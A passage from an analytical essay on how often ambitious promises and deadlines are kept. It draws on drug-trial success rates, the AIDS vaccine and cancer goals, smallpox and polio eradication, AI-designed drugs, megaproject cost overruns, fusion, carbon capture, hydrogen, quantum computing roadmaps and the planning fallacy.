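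An article in Bits&Chips argues instead that the improvement was inherent in the technology. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing also became exponentially cheaper, and the article contends that engineers cut off from the West would have achieved exponential progress too, though perhaps at a different pace. The wider data support the claim that a trend would have existed anyway, since beer and polyethylene became steadily cheaper without anyone promoting a law about them. The roadmap is more convincing as an explanation of the pace, but Flamm, who as a US official had helped shape the policy of opening Sematech to foreign companies, attributes part of that pace to stronger competition around the world.

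## Promises of cures and medical breakthroughs

Medical researchers usually can't tell whether a treatment works until they have tried it on patients, so they have no timetable for cures comparable to the one chip makers had in the 1990s. That timetable showed when the next generation of technology was due and which problems stood in the way.

### From laboratory to treatment

After laboratory and animal work, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. The company then applies for approval. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the success rates for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease.

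| Stage | Chance of passing | Left from 1,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 |

A drug has to pass every stage, so its overall chance is the product of the four:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, or 6.7%

About fourteen out of fifteen programmes fail after reaching human trials. For products still in the laboratory, *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance of approval below 1%.

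A deadline lowers the odds further. The median time from a drug's first test in a person to its approval reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). If about half of successful drugs take longer than that, a drug entering Phase I today has roughly a 3% chance of approval within a decade. A promise about a whole disease has better odds than one about a single drug because several teams may be working on the disease, but their drugs often depend on the same theory and fail together.

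The odds also vary by disease, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. The overall odds have fallen from the 10.4% reported in a 2014 analysis. Chancellor attributes part of the fall to companies dropping weak drugs sooner. There must be other causes too, because the remaining drugs should then have done better in later phases, but they did worse.

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found a much higher average success rate of 14.3% for 18 large companies. They counted each active ingredient once, so a drug tried against five diseases and approved for one counts as one success in one attempt. Chancellor's method would count it as one success in five. Chancellor's lower figure is the better guide to a promise to cure a particular disease.

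### What became of 101 promising discoveries

Trial statistics leave out discoveries that never reach a trial. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) includes them. It identified 101 articles published in six major science journals from 1979 to 1983 that clearly claimed a discovery could lead to a new treatment or means of prevention, then checked what had happened by October 2002.

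| Stage reached | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| Published article with a clear medical promise | 101 |
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

After about two decades, 5% of the promises had produced a licensed treatment. With so few successes, the true rate for claims of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 11%. Most of the discoveries that went unlicensed had never reached a randomised trial, but even among the 19 with a favourable trial, 14 were still unlicensed.

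Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also found that a discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Discoveries moved into trials about eight times as fast when the article reporting them had an author who worked in industry. Company money may have sped up the work, or companies may have picked the discoveries that were easiest to turn into products.

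In 2008 some of the same researchers published a follow-up in Science, which Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* discusses. They worked backwards from treatments that highly cited trials had found effective, and found a median of 24 years between the first description of a treatment and the earliest such trial. Even these successes mostly took far longer than the ten years people often promise.

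### An AIDS vaccine

On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text that McGinnis (1984), an official in her department, sent to colleagues. A government briefing note of the same day, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), more firmly predicted that a vaccine would be ready for clinical testing "within two years". The later timeline in the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* refers to production instead of testing, with Heckler hoping that a vaccine "could be produced within two years".

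Taken literally, Heckler's forecast that a vaccine would be ready for testing was not far off, since the first American trial of a candidate began in 1987. But more than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine. Most people who heard her would not have known that "ready for testing" means ready for Phase I, or that only 8.4% of programmes against infectious diseases get from there to approval.

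Heckler also hoped a blood test would be widely available within about six months. Regulators approved one in March 1985, a little over four months late. The test already worked in the laboratory and mainly needed scaling up, whereas nobody knew whether a vaccine was possible. Heckler later said the two-year vaccine estimate had come from Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had identified the virus, and that they had not known how difficult its replication would be.

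MIT Technology Review's *The Long Fight Ahead* (2010) looks back at a column by the science journalist Judith Randal, who mocked Heckler's date at the time. Randal went through the steps a vaccine would need, from growing the virus to animal tests and field trials, and guessed they would take six to eight years. Her method was better, but it accounted only for the time the steps would take, not for the chance that one would fail. She was more accurate when she could extend a trend. She wrote that the United States could well have 100,000 AIDS patients before the end of the decade, and it passed that number in 1989.

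### An end to cancer deaths by 2015

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Says Goal To End Suffering By 2015 Feasible* called this a controversial step in a field with "a history of unrealistic promises". In an interview titled *2015* (Miller, 2003), von Eschenbach explained that he did not mean curing every cancer. He said that by 2015 doctors could eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that people could live with them as they do with diabetes.

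He based his confidence on exponential growth, which he compared to a penny that doubles every day and is worth over five million dollars by day 30. As evidence, he cited the number of published papers on cancer, which had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That is one doubling every nine years. At that pace, there would be about two and a half times as many papers by 2015, which is healthy growth but far slower than the penny's.

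The bigger mistake was to extend the wrong trend. Von Eschenbach used papers to forecast deaths when he could have used the past death rate, as Farmer and Lafond used past costs to forecast costs. *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?* (Cooper and Paneth, 2020) reports that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by over 30% in 25 years. The most important cause was a decline in smoking, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the fall among men. At that average pace, the rate would fall by about 16% in twelve years. In 2015 nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer.

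In 2005 a senator asked what it would take to reach the goal by 2010, five years sooner. Von Eschenbach (2005) replied in *Director's Update* that an extra $4.2 billion over five years, about a sixth more than the institute's existing budget, could narrow the gap, although 2010 might not be "fully achievable". By March 2006 he was writing that "we are defined not by goals, but by accomplishments".

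### Genomic medicine by 2010

Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, made two sets of forecasts for 2010, which had opposite receptions. He reproduced one set, a slide of six predictions, in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) and judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats". He had predicted that genetic tests would be available for a dozen conditions, the risk of several of them could be reduced, primary-care doctors would start to practise genetic medicine, embryo testing would be widely available, the United States would ban genetic discrimination, and access would remain unequal.

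The prediction of a ban, which Congress did pass in 2008, could have turned out wrong, but unequal access was close to certain. None of the six predictions was that patients would be healthier, and Collins acknowledged in the same article that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

The other, much bolder set came from a lecture that Collins published in 1999. In 2019, Joyner and Paneth's *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* grouped its promises into six themes and concluded that none had been borne out for common diseases. In one of Collins's scenes, set in 2010, a young smoker quits after learning that his genes make him six times as likely to get lung cancer. Joyner and Paneth reply that nobody has found a gene with so large an effect on lung cancer, and that a review of 18 studies found that telling people their genetic risks did not change their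 behaviour. Smoking itself raises the risk at least twentyfold, which is more than the genetic risk that persuades the smoker in Collins's scene to quit.

Collins therefore scores six out of six on one list and zero out of six on the other. Neither grader was neutral, but most of the difference comes from what each list covered. Collins predicted on the slide that tests and services would exist, and in the lecture that they would work well enough to change medicine.

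Joyner and Paneth had already made a broader attack in *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016), written with John Ioannidis, a co-author of the study of 101 discoveries. They added stem-cell therapy and electronic health records to Collins's six themes and argued that none of the eight had measurably affected death rates, illness or life expectancy in the United States. Yet about $15 billion of the $26 billion that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave to outside researchers that year went to projects matching search terms such as "gene", "genome" and "stem cells". The $15 billion probably overstates spending on these ideas, since much ordinary biology mentions genes.

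Joyner and Paneth wrote that no targeted therapy for sickle cell anaemia had emerged sixty years after scientists found its genetic cause, but American regulators approved two gene therapies for the disease in December 2023. They also described the effects of new genetically driven drugs for cystic fibrosis as modest, a few months before regulators approved a far more effective combination. Life expectancy is a harsh test for such treatments, because even a perfect cure for a rare disease would barely change a national average. But these successes don't vindicate the forecasts about common diseases, which usually involve hundreds of genes, because sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each come from faults in a single gene.

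Collins argues in his defence that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. In *A genome story*, he hoped for a growing list of health benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes". In *Precision Medicine in 2030*, Denny and Collins (2021) expect larger patient studies, artificial intelligence and routine genome sequencing to keep transforming health care over the coming decade. They may be right, but appealing to the long term can excuse any missed date.

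### The genome sequence and smallpox

Collins and his colleagues did deliver the genome itself. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish by 2005, and it finished in 2003. Scientists already knew how to read DNA in 1990, so they needed only to do it faster and more cheaply, and they could track their progress by the falling cost of sequencing. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't handle, and other researchers filled those in by 2022. The project's goals had never included those stretches, so the promise can fairly be called kept.

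The campaign to eradicate smallpox missed its deadline by ten months. In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a ten-year programme starting in January 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Doctors had been vaccinating against smallpox since 1796, so the main invention the campaign needed already existed.

Eradication campaigns can fail even when the tools already exist. WHO launched a global campaign against malaria in 1955, using insecticides and drugs that worked well at first, but gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, so it is a poor guide to how such campaigns usually go.

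In 1988 WHO's members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The campaign missed that deadline and several later ones. Yearly cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, and two of the three types of wild virus are gone, but in 2024 the remaining type still paralysed 99 people in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Effective vaccine when the campaign began | Yes | Yes |
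| Animals that harbour the virus | None | None |
| Visible infections | Nearly all, with a distinctive rash | About 1 in 200 causes paralysis |
| Vaccine | One dose, stable in heat | Several doses, kept cold |
| Vaccine virus can cause outbreaks of the disease | No | Yes, with the oral vaccine |
| Date error | Under one year | At least 26 years |

The third row probably explains most of the difference, which the first two can't explain. Health workers could find each smallpox patient and vaccinate the people nearby, which let them stop an outbreak without reaching the whole population. By the time polio paralyses one child, some two hundred people may have caught the virus, so workers have to vaccinate nearly every child in a region, repeatedly.

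This makes polio campaigns much more vulnerable to war and distrust. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination over rumours about the vaccine, and polio spread from there to countries that had been free of it. Teams eliminated smallpox from Ethiopia during armed conflict, so war alone doesn't explain why polio has been harder to eradicate. Polio can be stopped, as it was in the Americas, which have had no wild polio since 1991. With only two diseases to compare, we can't measure how much each difference mattered. But doctors knew in 1988 that most polio infections were invisible, so they had good reason to expect a longer campaign than smallpox had needed.

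### Drugs found with AI

Companies now use AI to choose biological targets and design drugs, and some of those drugs have been in trials long enough to compare their success rates with those of earlier drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites a count of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Nearly 90% of those that completed Phase I passed it, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs historically. In Phase II, about 40% passed, which the review describes as normal.

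Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the same pattern in a small set of drugs from young companies. Drugs developed with AI passed Phase I 75% of the time, much more often than comparable drugs developed without it, but did only about as well in Phase II. Too few have finished Phase III to analyse.

It is unclear how much of the Phase I advantage comes from AI. Bender and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review, argue that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland's figures are consistent with this, because the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. If the whole advantage came from AI, replacing 47.3% with 75% in the earlier calculation would raise a drug's overall chance of success from 6.7% to 10.6%. That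 would be very valuable to the industry, but about nine in ten drugs would still fail.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Amodei's period starts only once sufficiently powerful AI exists, so his claim has no fixed deadline.

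Past success rates can't show whether predictions of cures from AI are right. The drugs with trial results came from older and much weaker AI systems than those of 2026, and trials can go faster when a treatment works very well. The first covid vaccines were authorised in the United States eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. But most people recover from covid, so scientists had good reason to think that a vaccine could work, and they have no such assurance for HIV or Alzheimer's disease. Showing that a drug prevents a disease that develops over decades may also take many years, however quickly AI finds the drug.

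The drugs already in trials limit how much can change in the next few years. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) forecasts that companies will launch 70 to 80 new drugs a year worldwide over the next five years, about the same as the 79 in 2025. "Ending disease" would also require getting treatments to everyone who needs them. Polio still exists decades after scientists invented a vaccine because the vaccine has not reached everyone. The Phase II results of drugs designed with today's models would be an earlier sign of whether the claims are on course, because Phase II has the lowest pass rate and AI has not yet raised it.

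## Fusion, carbon capture and other large engineering programmes

Project records show that engineers usually miss the date or the budget even on ordinary projects such as bridges, which, unlike new drugs, are known to be possible from the start. The records also show that engineers do much worse when the design is new.

### The record of 16,000 projects

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues maintain a database of more than 16,000 large projects. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the benefits their planners expected.

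This is a demanding test. A railway that opens a week late fails it, and so does the Sydney Opera House, which took almost three times as long as planned and cost fifteen times as much. The figures also don't show how many projects finished on time regardless of cost. That share must be at least 8.5%, and could be about 60% if every project that went over budget finished on time. The 0.5% is the weakest of the three figures because, as ENR's *Study* reports, Flyvbjerg has few data on benefits for most types of project. Going over budget doesn't always make a project bad, since in about a fifth of cases unexpectedly large benefits more than made up for the extra cost.

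The differences between types of project are more useful. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the inflation-adjusted costs of 11,011 projects with the owners' estimates at the final decision to build. The table shows ten of its 23 project types.

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
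| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors explain the pattern by how much builders can repeat the same work. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, whereas engineers design most of a nuclear plant for its particular site. Flyvbjerg's team calls solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines "modular natives". These four project types ran over budget by 12% on average, and the other 19 by 54%.

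Very large overruns differ even more. Among projects that went over budget, the chance that the cost exceeds x times the estimate roughly follows a Pareto distribution:

P(cost ratio > x) ∝ x^(−α)

For the modular projects, α is 2.63, so each doubling of x makes the outcome about six times rarer. For the others, α is 0.97, so each doubling only about halves the chance. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of past cases can jump whenever another extreme case is added. An owner who adds the average past overrun to a budget may therefore still have far too little.

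The modular theory needs a better test, though. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the project types by overrun and then classified the top four as modular, which guaranteed some gap between the groups. Pipelines count as modular and roads don't, although their overruns differ by a single percentage point. IT projects also make up more than half of the non-modular group. Without them, that group's average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%, still well above the modular group's 12%. The researchers ask others to repeat the work with new data, and outsiders can't freely inspect the existing database.

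Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised Flyvbjerg's earlier transport studies for using an unrepresentative sample and an ambiguous starting estimate (TransportXtra, *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*). Some researchers think costs rise mainly because a project's scope changes between conception and completion, while Flyvbjerg puts more weight on optimism and deliberate understatement of costs. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that careful studies must use one consistent baseline and keep their outliers.

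Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, argues that governments are effectively committed to many projects before anyone has assessed them thoroughly. Politicians often announce a date at that stage, long before the final decision from which Flyvbjerg now measures, so their promises have probably done worse than his figures suggest.

Boston University researchers found a similar pattern in energy projects, including power plants, dams, transmission lines and newer technologies. Across 662 projects in 83 countries, the average project cost 40% more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned (Balkan Green Energy News). Nuclear plants ran 102.5% over budget and had the longest delays (University of Chicago, 2025).

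Dams have the second-worst delays, after nuclear power, in the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019). They took 42% longer than planned on average, and the median overrun was 27%. A dam scheduled for eight years would typically take about ten, while a few take far longer and raise the average. These overruns have not shrunk in 60 years, so long experience with a type of project doesn't by itself make its dates reliable.

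### Fusion and its budgets

A fusion power plant would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A 1960 report predicted that Europe would have about 250 such plants within 20 years, according to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021).

The American fusion plan of 1976 was more careful, with a separate schedule for each of five budgets. A demonstration plant would run in 1990 with the largest budget, in 1993, 1998 or 2005 with the next three, and never with the smallest. The United States spent an average of about $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982, after which funding fell rapidly. Between 2000 and 2012 it spent $300 to $400 million a year. According to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications*, this was too little ever to succeed by the plan's own estimates.

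The dates therefore lapsed along with the budgets, but they might have been missed even with the money. The planners wanted funding, and they only partly understood the physics of the machine they were scheduling. In 1982, German researchers discovered a way of running the hot gas, or plasma, that roughly doubles how long it holds its heat. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, relies on this discovery, which nobody could have included in a 1976 schedule. The *History of Prime Movers* contends that $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have brought fusion power by the turn of the century. That is about thirty times what the United States spent in its peak years, and the claim can't be checked.

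Fusion projects that did get their money are a better test. The US government spent about $3.5 billion on the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. Its scientists set the end of September 2012 as their target date for getting more energy out of fusion than the lasers put in. They had predicted success using computer models, but the pellets didn't compress as expected, and the team succeeded only in December 2022. The facility exists mainly for research on nuclear weapons, so the success didn't bring a power plant much closer.

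ITER has had steady backing from 35 countries, and its dates have slipped too. The table's timeline comes from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

| Schedule set in | First operation planned for | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 2016 | |
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

ITER's starting date was further away in 2024 than in 2011, but the last row describes a different event. The 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test with "relatively minimal scientific value", according to ITER's *Baseline press conference summary* (2024), and engineers would then have spent years completing the machine. The 2034 date is the planned start of 27 months of research with a more complete machine. A fairer comparison is the date for using deuterium and tritium together, which ITER needs for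 its main experiments. That date moved from 2035 to 2039. It was 19 years away in 2016 and 15 years away in 2024, so the project got four years closer to its main goal in eight years.

Much of ITER's delay came from making large, unique parts fit together. According to Nuclear Engineering International, keeping the 2025 date would have meant running the machine with known defects. The engineers also replaced the planned beryllium lining with tungsten, which raised costs at first but should last longer. The pandemic disrupted suppliers and quality control, but the project had already missed several dates by then. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director, reported that assembly of the vacuum vessel was slightly ahead of the new plan, though that plan was only a year old and allowed much more time than the one it replaced.

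Even if ITER succeeds, anyone promising a fusion power plant would still have to secure a large supply of tritium. A one-gigawatt plant would burn about 160 kilograms a year, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*. Tritium barely occurs in nature, and the laboratories they list hold less than 100 grams each. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, while also collecting heat from the neutrons that turn the lithium into tritium. Rafelski and Steinmetz, who favour other kinds of fusion, consider this harder than scaling up the plasma. Advocates of conventional fusion reactors are more hopeful, but they also need a working system that does both.

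Lack of money is a good explanation for missing the dates set in 1976 but a poor one for the delays at ITER and the National Ignition Facility. A better-funded programme could have built several machines at once and run into the technical problems sooner, but it would still have had to solve them, and nobody in 1976 could have known how long that would take.

Rafelski and Steinmetz also plot fusion forecasts published between 1986 and 2025 against the years they named, with one trend line for demonstration plants and another for commercial power. If forecasts were converging on a real date, each line would approach the point where the predicted year equals the year of the forecast. The two physicists conclude that a conventional magnetic reactor won't arrive in the foreseeable future. The plot is a reasonable summary of how forecasters have behaved, but it is weak evidence about the reactors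 because the forecasts come from different people and concern different machines. Rafelski and Steinmetz also write that they would be surprised if no fusion reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039.

Private companies have also missed dates, several of which Manheimer (2024) lists in *Fusion*. Helion, which now promises electricity by 2028, once expected to reach scientific break-even by 2017. Tri Alpha was to have a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype within five years. Manheimer believes all the fusion start-ups will fail and quotes only broken promises, so his list can't show how often such promises are kept.

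### Carbon capture and hydrogen

We can calculate how often promises are kept for carbon capture and hydrogen projects, because databases record projects when companies announce them and still count those that their owners later quietly drop.

Carbon capture plants remove carbon dioxide from the exhaust gases of power stations or factories so that it can be stored underground. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) covers 39 American projects, 20 of which were built. Two people independently scored each project on 12 features, such as cost, location and public opposition, then discussed their differences. The researchers used two statistical models to find which features were associated with success, and asked 14 specialists to weigh the same features.

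Capital cost, the maturity of the technology and a credible source of revenue mattered in both models and to the specialists. Developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive projects and turned the other, the Kemper plant in Mississippi, into an ordinary gas power station. Kemper depended on a new kind of gasifier, whereas natural gas processors have separated carbon dioxide since the 1970s, and more than 70% of their proposed capture projects worldwide are running. Of the 15 successful industrial projects, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide for use in oil fields, where it helps to force out more oil.

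The specialists thought credible government incentives mattered most, but in one of the models the successful projects relied on them less than the failed ones did. Projects that promised many jobs also failed more often. Governments tend to support large, risky demonstrations, which also promise the most jobs, so neither result means that subsidies or jobs make projects fail.

Thirty-nine projects are too few to separate the effects of 12 overlapping features with much confidence, since the most expensive plants were often also the most novel. The scorers had read each project's history and probably knew how it ended, which could have influenced their scores for features that are hard to measure, such as credible revenue. The sample also leaves out 12 poorly documented American projects, which may have failed more often.

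Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024) report a much higher failure rate in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*. Of the capacity planned worldwide between 1972 and 2018, 88% never materialised, and in electricity generation the figure was over 90%. Part of the difference comes from counting capacity, which is what matters for a climate target, instead of projects. If companies build ten small plants and cancel two that are each twenty times as large, they have cancelled 17% of the projects but 80% of the capacity.

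Kazlou and his co-authors then use past failure rates to forecast the future. Under companies' 2022 plans, the world would be able to capture about 0.34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. If 88% of the planned new capacity fails, as in the past, the figure will be 0.07 billion. Early American nuclear power, another expensive and complicated technology, had a failure rate of 45%, which would give 0.2 billion. The two forecasts differ almost threefold, but both are far below the companies' plans.

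In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed 190 projects that were due to open in 2023 and make hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. In 2021, companies had announced 4.3 gigawatts of capacity for 2023, but only 0.3 gigawatts, or 7%, opened on time. The share for 2022 was 6%.

Even the 7% overstates how often early promises were kept. Virtually none of the capacity announced in 2021 opened on time; 86% was late and 14% had disappeared from the database. Nearly all of the 0.3 gigawatts must therefore have come from projects added to the list later. No project without a final investment decision kept its date. Even among capacity that had such a decision or was under construction in 2022, only 8% opened on schedule the following year.

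Odenweller and Ueckerdt say that the pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates made these unusually bad years, but they also give reasons that could last longer. Few customers have signed contracts to buy hydrogen at its current price, and governments have been slow to introduce the support they promised. Factories can mass-produce the stack of cells that splits the water, but engineers still have to adapt much of the surrounding plant to each site. Hydrogen projects can therefore be less repeatable than they look, and more like power stations than solar farms. Companies had announced 422 gigawatts for 2030, and 97% of that was still at the concept or feasibility stage.

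### Technology readiness levels

Maturity is easier to judge with technology readiness levels, a scale NASA devised to describe how thoroughly engineers have tested a technology. Kott and Perconti used it for military forecasts.

| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The principle holds, and early experiments suggest that the idea can work |
| 4 and 5 | The components work together, first in a laboratory and then in realistic conditions |
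| 6 and 7 | A prototype works in realistic conditions, and then where people will use it |
| 8 and 9 | The complete system has passed its tests, and then proved itself in use |

A low technology readiness level means that many tests lie ahead, and nobody knows how often a failed test will force a redesign. US government auditors had long blamed immature technology for late military satellites. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used records of past NASA programmes and found that the less mature the technology was at the start, the further programmes overran their schedules and the more those overruns varied. A manager who starts with immature technology therefore needs both a later deadline and a larger margin for delay. The sample was small, so the direction of the relationship is more reliable than its exact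 size.

A project can run years late even when its main technologies have high readiness ratings. By early 2007 NASA had brought the ten main new technologies of the James Webb Space Telescope to technology readiness level 6, and in 2009 it committed to launching the telescope in June 2014. It launched in December 2021. Each technology had worked separately, but engineers still had to assemble them into a telescope that would unfold in space, and workmanship errors and failed tests delayed the launch by years. The scale rates technologies one at a time and doesn't measure how hard they will be to combine.

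### Apollo and the quantum roadmaps

Apollo also had to combine many new machines, and it met Kennedy's end-of-the-1960s deadline with five months to spare. Contractors built the rocket, spacecraft and lander to order, and a failure in any of them could have killed the crew.

The physics of a Moon landing was well understood, and work on the rocket's main engine had begun in the 1950s. NASA also had an enormous budget, which peaked at over 4% of federal spending in 1966. Its planners had thought a landing possible in 1967, so Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade gave them about two extra years. They needed both years, because a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967 and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968.

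Later presidents set dates for a return to the Moon without funding comparable to Apollo's. In 2004 George W. Bush named 2020, and in 2019 the Trump administration named 2024. NASA missed both dates, even though it had already landed astronauts on the Moon six times. Safety standards and goals had changed since the 1960s, but the contrast with Apollo suggests that funding has a large effect on how soon a project finishes once people know it can be done. Fusion researchers did not yet know how to reach their goal, so Apollo is a poor guide to what a larger budget would have achieved in fusion.

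In 2002 a panel of researchers wrote a quantum computing roadmap for ARDA, an agency that funded research for American intelligence services. Its goal for 2012 was about 50 qubits with enough error correction to run a simple calculation. In 2011 a leading laboratory in Innsbruck was linking 14 qubits, without that kind of error correction. Google did not show until 2024 that its error-correcting code became more reliable as it used more qubits.

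IBM did far better with its 2020 roadmap. Besides Condor, it promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021 and 433 in 2022, and it delivered all three on time. These promises were about the size of a chip, which a manufacturer can largely control, and not about what anyone could calculate with it. When IBM introduced the 1,121-qubit Condor, it also introduced Heron, a 133-qubit chip that made fewer errors, and it based its next machines on Heron. Promises about size can still fail, as when the start-up Rigetti announced in August 2018 that it would build a 128-qubit chip within 12 months and didn't deliver it.

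IBM's 2025 roadmap is more like ARDA's. It promises that by 2029 a machine called Starling will perform 100 million operations on 200 error-corrected qubits. The chips, the links between them and the electronics that detect errors must all work together to achieve this. IBM has met its qubit-count targets on time, which shows that it can manage a chip programme but is weaker evidence that Starling will work by 2029.

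### Which features predict delay

The table compares some of these programmes on four features. The entries are rough judgements, and the results measure different things.

| Programme | Novelty at the start | Custom construction | New parts that must work together | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | Low | Little | Few | Usually secure | 1% over budget on average |
| Capture at gas processing plants | Low | Some | Few | Often secure | Over 70% of projects running |
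| Capture at power stations | Medium | Much | Many | Uncertain | About 90% of capacity not built |
| Green hydrogen due in 2023 | Medium | Some | Many | Uncertain | 7% on time |
| Apollo | Medium | Much | Many | Secure, very large | Met its date |
| ITER | High | Much | Many | Mostly secure | First operation at least 18 years late |

Uncertain revenue seems to lead to cancellation, and novelty to delay. A company that can't find a buyer can cancel its project, which is why many capture plants never opened. Governments rarely cancel a project like ITER after spending billions on it, so technical problems delay it instead. Someone judging a promise should therefore ask who will keep paying if the work takes twice as long.

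The effects of custom construction and of many interacting parts are harder to separate, because most programmes with one also have the other. Apollo shows that neither makes delay inevitable, but it relied on known physics and had two spare years and 4% of US government spending. Few programmes have such advantages. Without them, a new design that engineers must build to order and fit together for the first time has a poor chance of meeting its date, even if every component has already worked in a laboratory.

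## What promisers gain from ambitious dates

Planners usually know that projects like theirs have run late, yet they keep naming early dates. They may believe those dates, or they may name them because an early date helps win approval and money. Outsiders often can't tell which. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal, Jean Drapeau, promised a retractable stadium roof for the 1976 Olympics. He said the entire Games would cost $120 million. Builders finished the roof in 1989, and it cost $120 million by itself (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994).

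If planners honestly misjudge how long the work will take, their dates should be too early even when they gain nothing from an early date and know that someone will check. If they deliberately understate the time, their private estimates should be later than their public ones, and the bias should shrink when an early date brings no reward.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced it to planners working through the steps of the project at hand and giving too little weight to how long similar projects took. Planners leave out each possible obstacle because it is unlikely, but the chance of meeting at least one may be high. If ten independent problems could each delay a building, and each has a 10% chance of occurring,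 the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Safety margins are seldom large enough, because people start from the original estimate and adjust it too little.

Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, though they gave no figures. Buehler and colleagues supplied some evidence by asking 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The students expected to need 34 days on average, and those who finished took an average of 55. Only 30% finished by their best-estimate date, and only 49% by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible. The predictions were still informative, because students who named later dates generally finished later.

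In a second experiment, students predicted when they would complete everyday tasks. Buehler and colleagues told some of them that the purpose was to check their accuracy, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their academic projects on time, but they finished only 37% of them by the predicted date. In a third experiment, students thought aloud while making predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% about past experience, and 3% about problems that might arise.

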